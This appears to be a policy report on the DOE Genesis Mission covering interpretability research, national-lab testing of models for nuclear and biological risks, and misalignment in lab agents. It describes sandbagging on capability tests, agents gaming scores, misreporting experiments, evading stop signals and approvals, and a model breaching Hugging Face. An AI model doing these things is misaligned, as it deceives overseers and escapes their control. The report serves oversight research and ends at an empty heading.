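Some models are interpretable because they are simple enough to read. Suppose a laboratory replaces its swelling surrogate with the rule that a steel does not swell until the radiation dose reaches 20 units, and then swells by 1 percentage point for every further unit. An engineer can work out by hand that a dose of 30 units means 10 percent swelling, and can see that the rule ignores temperature, an omission that would be hard to notice in a neural network. But reading the rule doesn't show that it is true, and a rule this short will probably be less accurate than a network. AI can help find such rules. Under topic 21, on fluid flow, the Department of Energy wants AI to discover the equations that govern complex flows, and people could check those equations as they would any others.

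Attribution methods measure which inputs drove a prediction without simplifying the model. Scientists might change the surrogate's inputs one at a time and find that dose and temperature matter most, but that the name of the laboratory that supplied a record matters too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that methods that use only inputs and outputs cover a limited set of test cases. They can therefore miss a backdoor.

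A popular shortcut for explaining a language model's output is to read its attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that several studies have severely criticized using these weights as explanations and that attempts to settle the dispute were inconclusive. Scientists still use them widely, according to *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025).

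Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computations by examining its parameters, which are set during training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. One common tool is a probe, a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from the activations. Researchers have used probes to look for deceptive reasoning in language models, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). That makes this kind of interpretability the most relevant to misalignment. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. It might read the supplying laboratory's name from the surrogate's activations with 99 percent accuracy even if the name has no effect on its predictions.

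Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. *Physics Steering* (2025) applies this idea to a foundation model trained on physics data. Researchers could, for example, record the model's activations for turbulent and smooth flows, then subtract the smooth average from the turbulent one. They would then add the difference to the activations while the model predicts a smooth flow. If the predicted flow becomes turbulent, the model probably uses something like the concept of turbulence.

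This technique, called steering, is fragile. Its effect depends on where in the network researchers apply it and how strongly, and it can disturb unrelated behavior, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns. It may also remove a symptom and leave the cause. If scientists steered the hypothetical materials agent away from requesting easy tests, it might find another way to inflate its score.

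Researchers have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The lack of one would make this research awkward to fund through a call like the Department's, which requires each team to measure its success within months.

### What the Genesis documents ask for

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* and the 2026 call use these words for several things and rarely explain them, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

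| Subject | Wording | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors (topic 4) | "explainable AI solutions" | Results that engineers and regulators can follow |
| Structural materials (12.B) | "interpretable AI models" | Models that help scientists understand a material |
| Water forecasts (15.C) | "explainable AI" | Tools for analyzing Earth system models |
| Power grid (16.B) | "transparency" | Recommendations that operators can understand and check |
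| Scientific software (18.E) | "interpretable performance diagnostics" | Clear reasons why a program runs slowly |
| Fluid flow (21.A) | "interpretability" | Models that respect known physical laws |
| Nuclear emergencies (NNSA) | "transparent, auditable AI" | Records and approvals that people can inspect |

The wording in 18.E is the easiest to misread. In supercomputing, "performance" usually means speed, and focus area 18.D is about finding bottlenecks in code. Such a tool might show that a simulation spends 80 percent of its time moving data between processors, which explains the simulation's speed but not how an AI model reached a conclusion.

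For reactors, the "explainable" AI is supposed to include agents and autonomous laboratories, which are too complicated to read like a formula, so engineers may have to rely on explanations that the AI writes itself. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that such an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting what the model computed. Suppose the materials agent picks an alloy because it passes an easy screening test, but writes that the alloy's high nickel content should limit swelling. An engineer would probably accept this reason because it is sound metallurgy, even though it had nothing to do with the choice. A reviewer could be less careful with an explanation like this than with no explanation.

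The grid work has a different difficulty, because the Department wants decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster. An operator who now takes ten minutes over a decision would have between 6 and 30 seconds. That is enough time to read an explanation, such as that a power line is close to its limit, but not to check whether it was the model's real reason, so the explanations would need thorough testing before operators relied on them.

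NNSA wants "transparency" mostly in the form of audit logs and human approval. The U.S. Department of Energy promises a record of every search, analysis and decision in its work on safety rules at nuclear facilities. Because such logs record what an agent did, they help catch agents that report experiments they never ran, a common failure in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The logs may not show why an agent acted as it did.

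Focus area 21.A covers neural networks trained to obey known scientific laws, such as conservation of mass. The Department of Energy expects this training to improve interpretability. It should at least make the outputs more plausible, but the networks' internal computations may be just as hard to interpret.

The call's best argument for studying the inner workings of models is in topic 20, on cybersecurity, where the Department says that the "black box" nature of advanced models may make tampering hard to detect. A team could have proposed interpretability research under this topic as a way to find backdoors, although the Department did not suggest it. Elsewhere in the call, the Department asks for "mechanistic" understanding of plasmas and soils, not of AI models.

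Of the 278 projects selected in July, only Auburn's project on metal fatigue has "interpretable" in its title, and no title mentions explainability. Mariel Pettee's project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, "Principles of Foundation Models for Particle and Nuclear Physics", may come closest to research on the models themselves, but the principles could equally be about how to build them. The Department may have left research on how models reach their outputs to DARPA.

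### Two papers from Argonne

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers since 2025 found two clear examples of interpretability research, both with Argonne authors. There are probably more, because the searches named only Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos out of the 17 laboratories.

Shilpika and colleagues developed an attribution method with funding from the Department's Office of Science. It scores how much each word of a prompt contributed to a language model's response. Suppose a scientist asks which of three steels will swell least at 500 degrees, and the model answers "steel B". The method compares two probabilities: that of the answer given the full prompt, and that of the answer if the number 500 were unknown. The score is the logarithm of their ratio:

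score = log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with one word unknown) ]

If the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.01, the ratio is 8 and the score is about 2.1. A word that made no difference would score zero. The method computes the second probability by replacing "500" with each word in the model's vocabulary and averaging the results, giving more weight to words that fit the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each replacement is given the words on both sides.

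Their method has no settings for the user to adjust, which makes it harder to tune until the explanation looks right. But scoring one response exactly takes five million evaluations with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a prompt of 50 words. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how well it would work on everyday research questions. They also say that it does not describe the model's decision process. A high score for "500" would show that the answer depends on the temperature, but the model could have applied a law of metallurgy or drawn on a partly memorized table.

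*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) examines the activations inside a language model. Support for the work included computing time at Argonne, a Department of Energy fellowship, and Argonne's AuroraGPT project, which develops language models for science. A language model processes text in layers, and normally only the last layer's activations are turned into probabilities for the next word. A lens is a small add-on that does the same with activations from an earlier point. Given "The metal with the highest melting point is", a lens might show "iron" as the most likely next word halfway through the model and "tungsten" near the end. Researchers train the lens to match the model's final prediction, so they don't need hand-labeled examples.

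Lenses have had too many parameters to be used throughout a large model. If each set of activations contains 4,096 numbers, an ordinary lens has about 17 million parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues restrict the form of the lens so that it needs only about half a million. They built 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, six at each of its 80 layers and two more. Together, these lenses had about 90 percent fewer parameters than an older design with one-sixth as many lenses.

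The smaller lenses are less exact. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers, a small lens and a full-size one agreed on the most likely next word 70 percent of the time on average, and only 57 percent of the time at the first layer. A lens of the new design with as many parameters as the full-size one still agreed with it only 79 percent of the time. The most likely word therefore often depends on how researchers build and train the lens, so a single reading is weak evidence of what the model was computing.

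Pettyjohn and colleagues tested their lenses on three problems from earlier research: detecting instructions an attacker has hidden in a prompt, locating the source of toxic language, and supplying a fact the model needs to answer a multi-step question. They reproduced the main published results with much less computation. They also found that the part of the model where a behavior is easiest to see may not be the best place to change it. A laboratory that spots a problem with one lens might therefore achieve little by intervening at the same point.

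The training target seriously limits a lens's usefulness for detecting misalignment. A lens is trained to predict what the model will eventually write, so it can skip intermediate steps and may miss something the model computes but never writes down, such as a reason for requesting easy tests.

Both methods also need data that companies may not provide. A lens needs the model's activations, and the attribution method needs detailed probabilities, which are easy to get only when researchers run the model themselves. Both methods therefore suit models with downloadable weights much better than the commercial models that laboratory staff use through AmSC.

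### Whether studying physics models helps with general ones

One reason to study scientific models is that researchers can check interpretability methods against known physical quantities. In a simulation of heat flow, they know the exact temperature at every point. If a method identifies certain activations as the model's representation of temperature, they can compare those activations with the simulated temperature in a million cases. Researchers have no comparable measurement of an intention to deceive in a language model, but they probably shouldn't trust a method to detect one if it can't find temperature in a heat-flow model.

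The record so far is mixed. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes promising results for models of proteins but a "cautionary tale" for Geneformer and scGPT, two models of single cells. It also points out that known science is an imperfect check on interpretability methods, because interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*". A network can predict heat flow well without representing temperature as a physicist would. If a method finds no representation of temperature, the method may have failed, or the network may not have one. *Physics Steering* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Physics data are numbers, whereas text is already made of human concepts, so there is less reason to expect a model trained on physics data to organize its activations around our concepts.

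A more basic objection is that small physics models lack the traits that make general models hard to judge. The swelling surrogate, for example, cannot recognize a test or hide anything, so a method could explain it perfectly and still fail on an agent that does both. Some tools also would not transfer without redesign. The Argonne lenses turn activations into words, but a model that outputs temperatures has no vocabulary from which to draw those words.

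This objection is convincing for surrogates but much weaker for the language-model agents that the Department wants to run its laboratories. These agents could game their scores, but they work on questions that a robotic laboratory can often settle by measurement. If researchers think that certain activations mark the tests an agent requests only to raise its score, they can have the robots repeat those tests under realistic conditions and see whether the alloys fail. Few people who study general-purpose chatbots can check an explanation so directly.

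## Testing commercial models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks

Nobody can safely check a chatbot's advice on nuclear weapons by following it. Experts have to compare the advice with what they already know, and much of that knowledge is classified. NNSA and the laboratories can therefore do tests that no company could do alone. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on biological risks. The Genesis Mission does not seem to have funded either project.

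### Why companies need the laboratories

If a chatbot gives a long, confident answer about which metals suit the rotors of enrichment centrifuges, the company's safety team may be unable to tell whether the answer is textbook material, a plausible mistake or something governments have kept secret for decades. US law treats information about making nuclear weapons and their fuel as classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. An accurate answer key for testing chatbots on this subject could therefore be classified.

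The same physics applies to reactors and weapons, so a model that refused all nuclear questions would also refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic notes that an overcautious model might refuse to help with ordinary nuclear engineering coursework. Companies need to separate legitimate questions from dangerous ones, and government experts know best where to draw that line.

The laboratories are less essential in chemistry and biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and companies can hire their own experts. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemical risks. Scale made it through a partnership with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Here the laboratories'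 main advantages are probably their equipment and their staff's ability to work with classified intelligence about other countries' weapons.

### How a test works

The details of NNSA's procedure are not public, but a test of this kind generally has five steps:

1. Experts choose a threat, such as a model helping a trained engineer past an obstacle that has held up real weapons programs.
2. They work out how far the engineer would get with a search engine and a good library, since an answer found in any textbook adds little danger.
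3. Red-teamers question the model directly and in disguise, and follow up as a persistent user would.
4. Experts with security clearances grade the answers for accuracy and for how much they add to public sources.
5. The testers tell the company what to fix, as far as secrecy allows.

Grading takes expertise because a dangerous-sounding answer may be wrong, and following a useless design could even set a bomb-maker back. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a model that refuses may still contain the information and reveal it to someone who asks more cleverly. Testers can therefore also question a version without the company's safeguards to find out how much information the model has, and use the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work.

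The last step is awkward because advice on what to block can reveal a secret. If NNSA told a company to stop its model from discussing one obscure alloy, anyone who read the instruction would learn that the alloy mattered.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The partners did not disclose what they found.

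In August 2025, Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

Checking the classifier was difficult because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

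The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts but 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. If it was about 315, the classifier missed roughly 12 of 230 harmful prompts and passed all 85 or so benign ones.

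Eighty-five benign prompts are too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of benign conversations would still have about an 18 percent chance of flagging none of the 85. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million benign conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones the partners had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing those prompts would inflate the scores.

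Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, so the result does not show whether the classifier would catch a weapons-maker who took care to sound like a student.

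The classifier has two limits that better accuracy would not remove. NNSA could share only warning signs that were safe to disclose, so the classifier may do worst on the most sensitive subjects. It also protects only models a company runs on its own computers, because someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifier.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Sharing it could matter more than the classifier's exact score, because a user whose request Claude refuses can try a competitor's model.

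### The dispute over Anthropic in 2026

A political dispute soon complicated the partnership with NNSA. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

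The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about safety tests. PBS quoted retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan as saying Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings. A broad order to stop using it could easily have stopped the testing too. Neither side seems to have said publicly whether the joint work continued.

Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without NNSA's help, but it would have trouble updating the list of warning signs or finding out whether a new model had crossed a threshold that only NNSA could identify. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model, has a separate section on radiological and nuclear risks. Such a section would be much less informative without the government's experts.

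### Biological tests with OpenAI

In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a test of whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people do practical work in a biology laboratory. Participants would carry out and troubleshoot standard tasks with harmless materials. Los Alamos said it would be the first such experiment with frontier models that handle images and sound as well as text. Images and sound mattered because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. In an example from OpenAI, a user who doesn't know the equipment points a camera at it and asks the model what is wrong.

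The planned measure was uplift, or how much the model's help improves people's work. Suppose eight of 20 people succeed at a task without the model, and 12 of another 20 succeed with it. If the model made no difference and everyone had an even chance of success, a gap at least that large in the model's favor would still occur about 13 percent of the time. Convincing results need more people, and each of them occupies a laboratory bench for hours or days.

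Using harmless tasks makes the experiment safe but limits what researchers can conclude from it. A model that helps people grow ordinary bacteria might be of little use for a dangerous pathogen, which can be harder to obtain and handle. The model might also refuse to help with the pathogen. The results would also depend on who took part, since a novice has more to learn from the model than an experienced biologist.

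Los Alamos and OpenAI do not appear to have published the results. In a later announcement about its work with the national laboratories, OpenAI called the collaboration successful and said it expected broader safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Successful" could mean that the model gave little dangerous help or only that the experiment ran smoothly.

The later partnership also included consultations on AI safety, but in these, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise the laboratories on how they used OpenAI's models for national security. Their advice could keep a laboratory from relying on a model for something it does badly, but it does not give the government an independent test of the model.

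### The interagency task force

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is the main body for coordinating federal tests of this kind. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members included the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Pacific Northwest was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

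TRAINS members develop tests together, red-team models and assess risks in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Leading American developers had also agreed to let the government evaluate new models through TRAINS before release. The announced focus was cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not include nuclear risks, perhaps because NNSA already had its own arrangements for them.

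The other new federal testing programs of 2026 focused mainly on hacking, and the Energy Department is not in charge of them. An executive order in June created a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a qualifying model before its first release to selected partners. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests, weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

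The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors under the June order. Nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories have that legal status, but the four centers the Federation names are all outside the Department. The Federation chose them for their experience in AI and cybersecurity and their existing ties to the agencies that run the assessment. This seems sensible for hacking tests, since knowledge of nuclear weapons helps little in judging a cyberattack on a bank.

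The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, does not seem to give the laboratories any testing role either. Its announced job is to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists members from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the members named in these reports comes from the Department of Energy, but Clayton, as director of national intelligence, could ask the laboratories for help.

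### Who pays for the tests

Nobody has published a budget for this work, but the partners' descriptions show roughly what each side contributed.

| Work | Government's contribution | Company's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests of Claude | NNSA staff and a secure environment | Access to the models |
| Nuclear classifier | Warning signs, example prompts and checks of the results | Building, testing and running the classifier |
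| Biological tests at Los Alamos | Scientists and laboratory facilities | GPT-4o |
| TRAINS | Each agency's own experts and equipment | Models to test before release |

NNSA's share probably came from its regular budget. A company can also pay a laboratory as an outside customer, and OpenAI may have done so at Los Alamos, but neither organization has given a figure. TRAINS has no announced budget of its own, so a laboratory that joins it needs other funding.

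The cost could be modest. Ten full-time testers would cost about $2 million to $4 million a year if each costs about as much as a researcher on the laboratories' discretionary projects. That is a little less than Genesis is probably spending on its eight projects about attacks. The number of testers is a guess, and computers that can run a frontier model on classified data would add to the cost.

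The Genesis Mission does not appear to contribute to this testing. Its 2026 call had no focus area on misuse, and the partner support that the Department of Energy announced in July is for the Mission's science. Its agreements with companies do not seem to require testing either. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* describes aims such as automating experiments and speeding up simulations. Anthropic's announcement about Genesis mentions the nuclear classifier only as a past project with the Department. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually set out intentions and leave the details to later contracts, so those contracts could still include testing terms.

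Under a separate Genesis agreement, the Office of Science and NIST plan to work on quantum science, biotechnology and materials rather than testing, according to Bennet's *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (2026).

Because the details of the testing are secret, outsiders can't know what NNSA asked Claude, how well it answered or whether later models did better. NNSA may be testing other companies' models without announcing it. The lack of public results is therefore not evidence that the models are safe or that the testing has stopped.

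### Could the laboratories also test a model's own behavior?

NNSA's tests assess the risk of misuse, but misalignment could make their results wrong. Tests of dangerous knowledge are accurate only if the model answers as well as it can. A model that recognized the test could deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and graders would then underestimate its knowledge. To check for this, testers could briefly retrain the model on a few correct answers. If its score on other questions then rose far more than those answers could explain, it had probably been sandbagging.

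Public test questions often end up in models' training data, so a model may come to recognize them. Classified questions should never appear there, but a model could still detect that it was being tested, because few ordinary users ask a long series of questions about weapons.

Secure facilities could also give researchers access to a model's internal computations. If a company brought its weights into a laboratory, researchers could use probes to look for signs that the model contained relevant information missing from its answers. They might even do this with an unreleased model that the company would never let outsiders download. The 2024 agreement between the Departments of Energy and Commerce provides some basis for wider tests. In it, the Department of Energy (2024) says it can evaluate AI systems' robustness and vulnerabilities as well as national security threats.

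One good reason for caution is that graders who can spot a flaw in a weapons design in seconds may not know how to tell deception from an ordinary mistake. NNSA would have to hire or train different people, and any time its weapons experts spent on the new work would be taken from the job that only they can do.

Secrecy does much more harm in research on misalignment than in research on weapons risks. Few outsiders need to see a correct answer about bomb design, but other scientists need to see how a test for deception works so that they can repeat it and find its flaws. A computer cut off from the internet is also a poor place to observe an agent whose worst behavior might involve outside systems.

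Companies already do some of this testing. The Opus 4.6 system card has sections on deception and on whether the model recognizes tests without saying so. An independent check would still be valuable because a company has a commercial interest in releasing its model. The Federation of American Scientists favors federally funded centers partly because they do not depend on developers' money. The Energy Department's laboratories are less clearly independent, since Genesis relies on AI companies for models and computing. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that closer ties also make any theft of intellectual property more damaging. A laboratory that held several companies' unreleased models would be an obvious target.

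Checks for sandbagging are the easiest extension to justify, because NNSA needs them to trust the results of its existing tests and they require only a few additional specialists. The case for having NNSA test models' behavior in general is much weaker, because most of that work does not need nuclear secrets and would benefit from being public. The laboratories' open facilities are better suited to it, particularly for testing agents that will run scientific experiments. Researchers there could test whether agents game their scores, and could publish what they find.

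## Misalignment and loss of control in the laboratories' work

None of the Genesis Mission's known projects is mainly about misalignment, although about 40 of the 278 projects selected in July mention AI agents in their titles. The Mission also aims to build models that improve themselves, so a model's behavior may change after it passes its tests. Two bills in Congress would have the Department of Energy test companies' most advanced models for deception. Neither seems to require tests of the agents that will run experiments in the Department's own laboratories.

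### What counts as misalignment research

A project counts as work on misalignment or loss of control if it studies AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, or develops ways to detect, prevent or correct this. One way to apply this test is to imagine an AI that makes no mistakes, that nobody has tampered with and whose users are all honest. A project on error margins would have nothing to study in that case, so it does not count. A project on whether the hypothetical materials agent requests easy tests to raise its score does count, because an agent that made no mistakes could still do this and would be better at finding easy tests.

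Gaming a score is a form of misalignment, but fixing the score is usually engineering rather than misalignment research. If scientists notice that the materials agent picks convenient temperatures, they may simply test every sample at 500 degrees, which solves their problem but teaches them little about other agents. The work would count as misalignment research if they built 20 scores with different loopholes, trained agents on all of them, and tested whether a detector developed on ten of the loopholes also worked on the other ten.

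Daniel O'Malley's project at Los Alamos is a hard case of this kind. It would use reinforcement learning to teach AI to write scientific code. Its title closely matches focus area 18.B, under which the Department of Energy wanted AI to turn a description of a scientific problem into equations and then into fast, documented code. The title also mentions "measurement-based" rewards, which are probably rewards for measured results such as speed and accuracy.

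If programs are scored on speed and on matching 100 known answers, the model could write one that stores all 100 answers and returns them instantly. O'Malley's team could catch this by hiding half of the answers from the model. A program that matches all of the visible answers but only a tenth of the hidden ones has not solved the problem. Any careful team would run this check, so it alone does not make the project misalignment research. The project would qualify if it studied whether more capable models cheat more often, or learn to disguise the stored answers after a penalty.

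Yihui Ren's MARS project at Brookhaven would use reinforcement learning to train groups of agents to generate scientific hypotheses. Cheating could be harder to catch because there is no list of correct answers to hide from the agents. If other AI models score the hypotheses, the agents may learn to write whatever those models score highly. The project's title doesn't indicate how MARS will score its agents or whether the team will look for this problem.

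### A human stop

A stop button in a self-driving laboratory is ordinary engineering that factories have used for a century, though many people would count a laboratory that has one as safe from loss of control. SAFE-BOLT, the University of Texas project on robot arms, seems to be about preventing clumsy or forceful movements, which can hurt people whatever the AI's aims are.

Human control also gets harder as laboratories speed up. A team at Carnegie Mellon plans software to run "massively parallel" experiments across many autonomous laboratories. A person who needs two minutes to approve an experiment can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. If ten laboratories each propose 100 experiments a day, 760 of the 1,000 will have to wait or go ahead without approval. For those that go ahead, the main safeguard is the stop button, which works only if someone notices a reason to press it.

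An agent might also learn to avoid being stopped, even if it has no hostility to people. If its score falls whenever a person interrupts it, training reinforces behavior that prevents interruptions, such as splitting a large order of chemicals into small ones that need no approval.

Research on stopping an AI agent would count as research on loss of control if it tested whether the agent keeps working after a stop signal. Researchers could run the agent in a simulated laboratory, send the signal at random moments and record whether any work continued. To be 95 percent confident that the agent ignores fewer than one signal in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 signals without a failure. The result would hold only under conditions like those in the test, and only if the agent did not recognize the simulation.

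Apollo Research (2025), an organization that studies deception by AI models, proposed a similar approach for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Both would add tests for scheming, and tests of whether safeguards hold against an uncooperative model, to their existing trials of new equipment. They would then compare the results with failure rates they had agreed in advance to accept. The Department of Energy could do the same for laboratory agents, since it already sets such limits for accelerators and reactors.

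### Provable reasoning

Focus area 19.A, on mathematical reasoning, mostly concerns error, but software that rejects false proofs also limits a misaligned model's ability to pass them off as valid.

The main risk is that the model proves an easier statement than the one it was given. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that a reactor's control program always keeps the fuel below a certain temperature. A model rewarded for finished proofs might add the assumption that the coolant pumps never fail. The proof could then be valid but useless to the engineers. Research on preventing such substitutions would count as misalignment research, but most of 19.A seems to be about making models better at proving theorems, which would not count on its own.

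It is similarly unclear whether a Johns Hopkins project on "verifiable" AI agents for cooling data centers counts as misalignment research. If the team can prove that an agent never lets the servers overheat, that limit will hold even if the agent games its score for saving electricity. The project would count if the team wanted to restrain agents with unknown aims, but the title suggests that its main goal is better cooling.

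### What the laboratories are known to be doing

About 40 of the July projects have agents in their titles. The agents would do work as varied as designing fusion devices, looking for minerals, searching for rare particle decays and helping write the safety case for a nuclear waste repository. Only a few of the titles suggest any work on making the agents reliable. The clearest example is North Carolina State's project on defending agents from attack. CASCADE has "agentic error governance" in its title, but the University of North Carolina at Charlotte describes it as a project about errors from compressed data.

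The October awards do not change this. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 large projects, at least nine of which are scientific or engineering applications. One of them, MOAT-Core, will build a shared system to autonomously design and run particle accelerators at several laboratories.

ModCon is the most likely place for misalignment research within Genesis. A presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) lists separate ModCon teams for agents, "AI Self Improvement", model evaluation, and safety and security. The safety team's known work is on uncertainty, explanations and weaknesses that an attacker could use, which is not clearly misalignment research. However, ModCon includes both people who build self-improving models and people who test models for safety, which few organizations do, and the safety team could start work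 on misalignment without a new competition.

The university-led study *Into the Unknown*, for which current and former laboratory scientists supplied the research problems, comes closest to meeting the test. It found that agents reported experiments they had never run, which is at least partly a finding about misalignment. But Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents can do research. They did not try to establish why the agents misreported their work or how to train them not to.

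The conclusion that nothing in Genesis qualifies is based on all the July titles, the descriptions of nine of the 12 large October projects, the focus areas of the 2026 call and ModCon's accounts of its teams. The evidence does not include project abstracts, a systematic search of the laboratories' publications, or their job and program pages. A laboratory could easily be paying three people from discretionary funds to study deceptive agents without this evidence showing it. A large program would be much harder to miss, unless it were classified.

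### Models that improve themselves

The Department of Energy cites the July 2025 law that funded "self-improving" models as part of its legal authority for the 2026 call. ModCon's job is to "build and deploy" such models, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The department also mentions them in the purpose clause of a sample award agreement, published in *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*.

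An "other transaction" (OT) is a flexible agreement outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that every company selected for funding must negotiate one. The July projects involve 157 companies, so many of them may sign a document that names self-improving AI as a goal, even if their project is about drilling or magnets.

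The phrase's meaning ranges from software that automatically retrains a model when new data arrive to an AI that redesigns itself or builds its successor with little human direction. The Department's examples are closer to automatic retraining. The grid model in focus area 16.A should "continuously refine its performance" and adapt to new challenges, and under 18.D, models that predict how fast a program will run should keep learning from measured results.

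Even mild self-improvement can change what a model optimizes for. Suppose the grid model retrains every week on which of its recommendations human operators accepted. It could gradually learn to recommend what busy operators are likely to approve, which is not always what keeps the grid stable. If each update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a bad habit that the tests missed, the chance of at least one after 100 updates, or about two years, would be 63 percent. The operators could not avoid the problem by freezing the model, because the grid changes. They would have to test the model after every update, checking both how accurately it predicts voltages and what it recommends to tired operators.

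This danger is small for many Genesis projects. Michigan State's project on "self-evolving" digital twins, for instance, would keep a computer model of an ion accelerator up to date. Such a model can become inaccurate, but it cannot plan or deceive. The concern is much greater for language-model agents that learn from their own results and decide which experiments to run next.

### Rules for agents on the Platform

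The executive order has rules for the Platform's data and users but none specifically for its agents. It does not establish which actions need a person's approval, what an agent must log or who can shut it down. AmSC may well have such rules in its operating policies, so the gap shows only that the president did not require them. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* include separate documents on data use, patents and data rights but none devoted to agents, though any of these documents could contain a clause on the subject.

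Such rules matter more on AmSC than on a single computer because AmSC connects several sites. An agent might start at Oak Ridge, run simulations at Argonne and order samples from a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. If it shares an account with the scientist who launched it, the records won't show which of them placed the order. If it can edit its own logs, they are poor evidence of what it did. And if staff at Oak Ridge stop the agent, its simulations may keep running at Argonne unless the stop command also cancels jobs there. Separate accounts, protected logs and a stop command that works across sites are fairly cheap, and would also help against hackers and malicious users.

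The risk is practical, because companies' models entered real computer systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, an attack that Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes as inadvertent and autonomous. OpenAI is also a Genesis partner of the Department of Energy, so similar models could end up directing laboratory equipment. The hack is good evidence that a model can exceed its intended limits without a malicious user, but weaker evidence that it would hide doing so.

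### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

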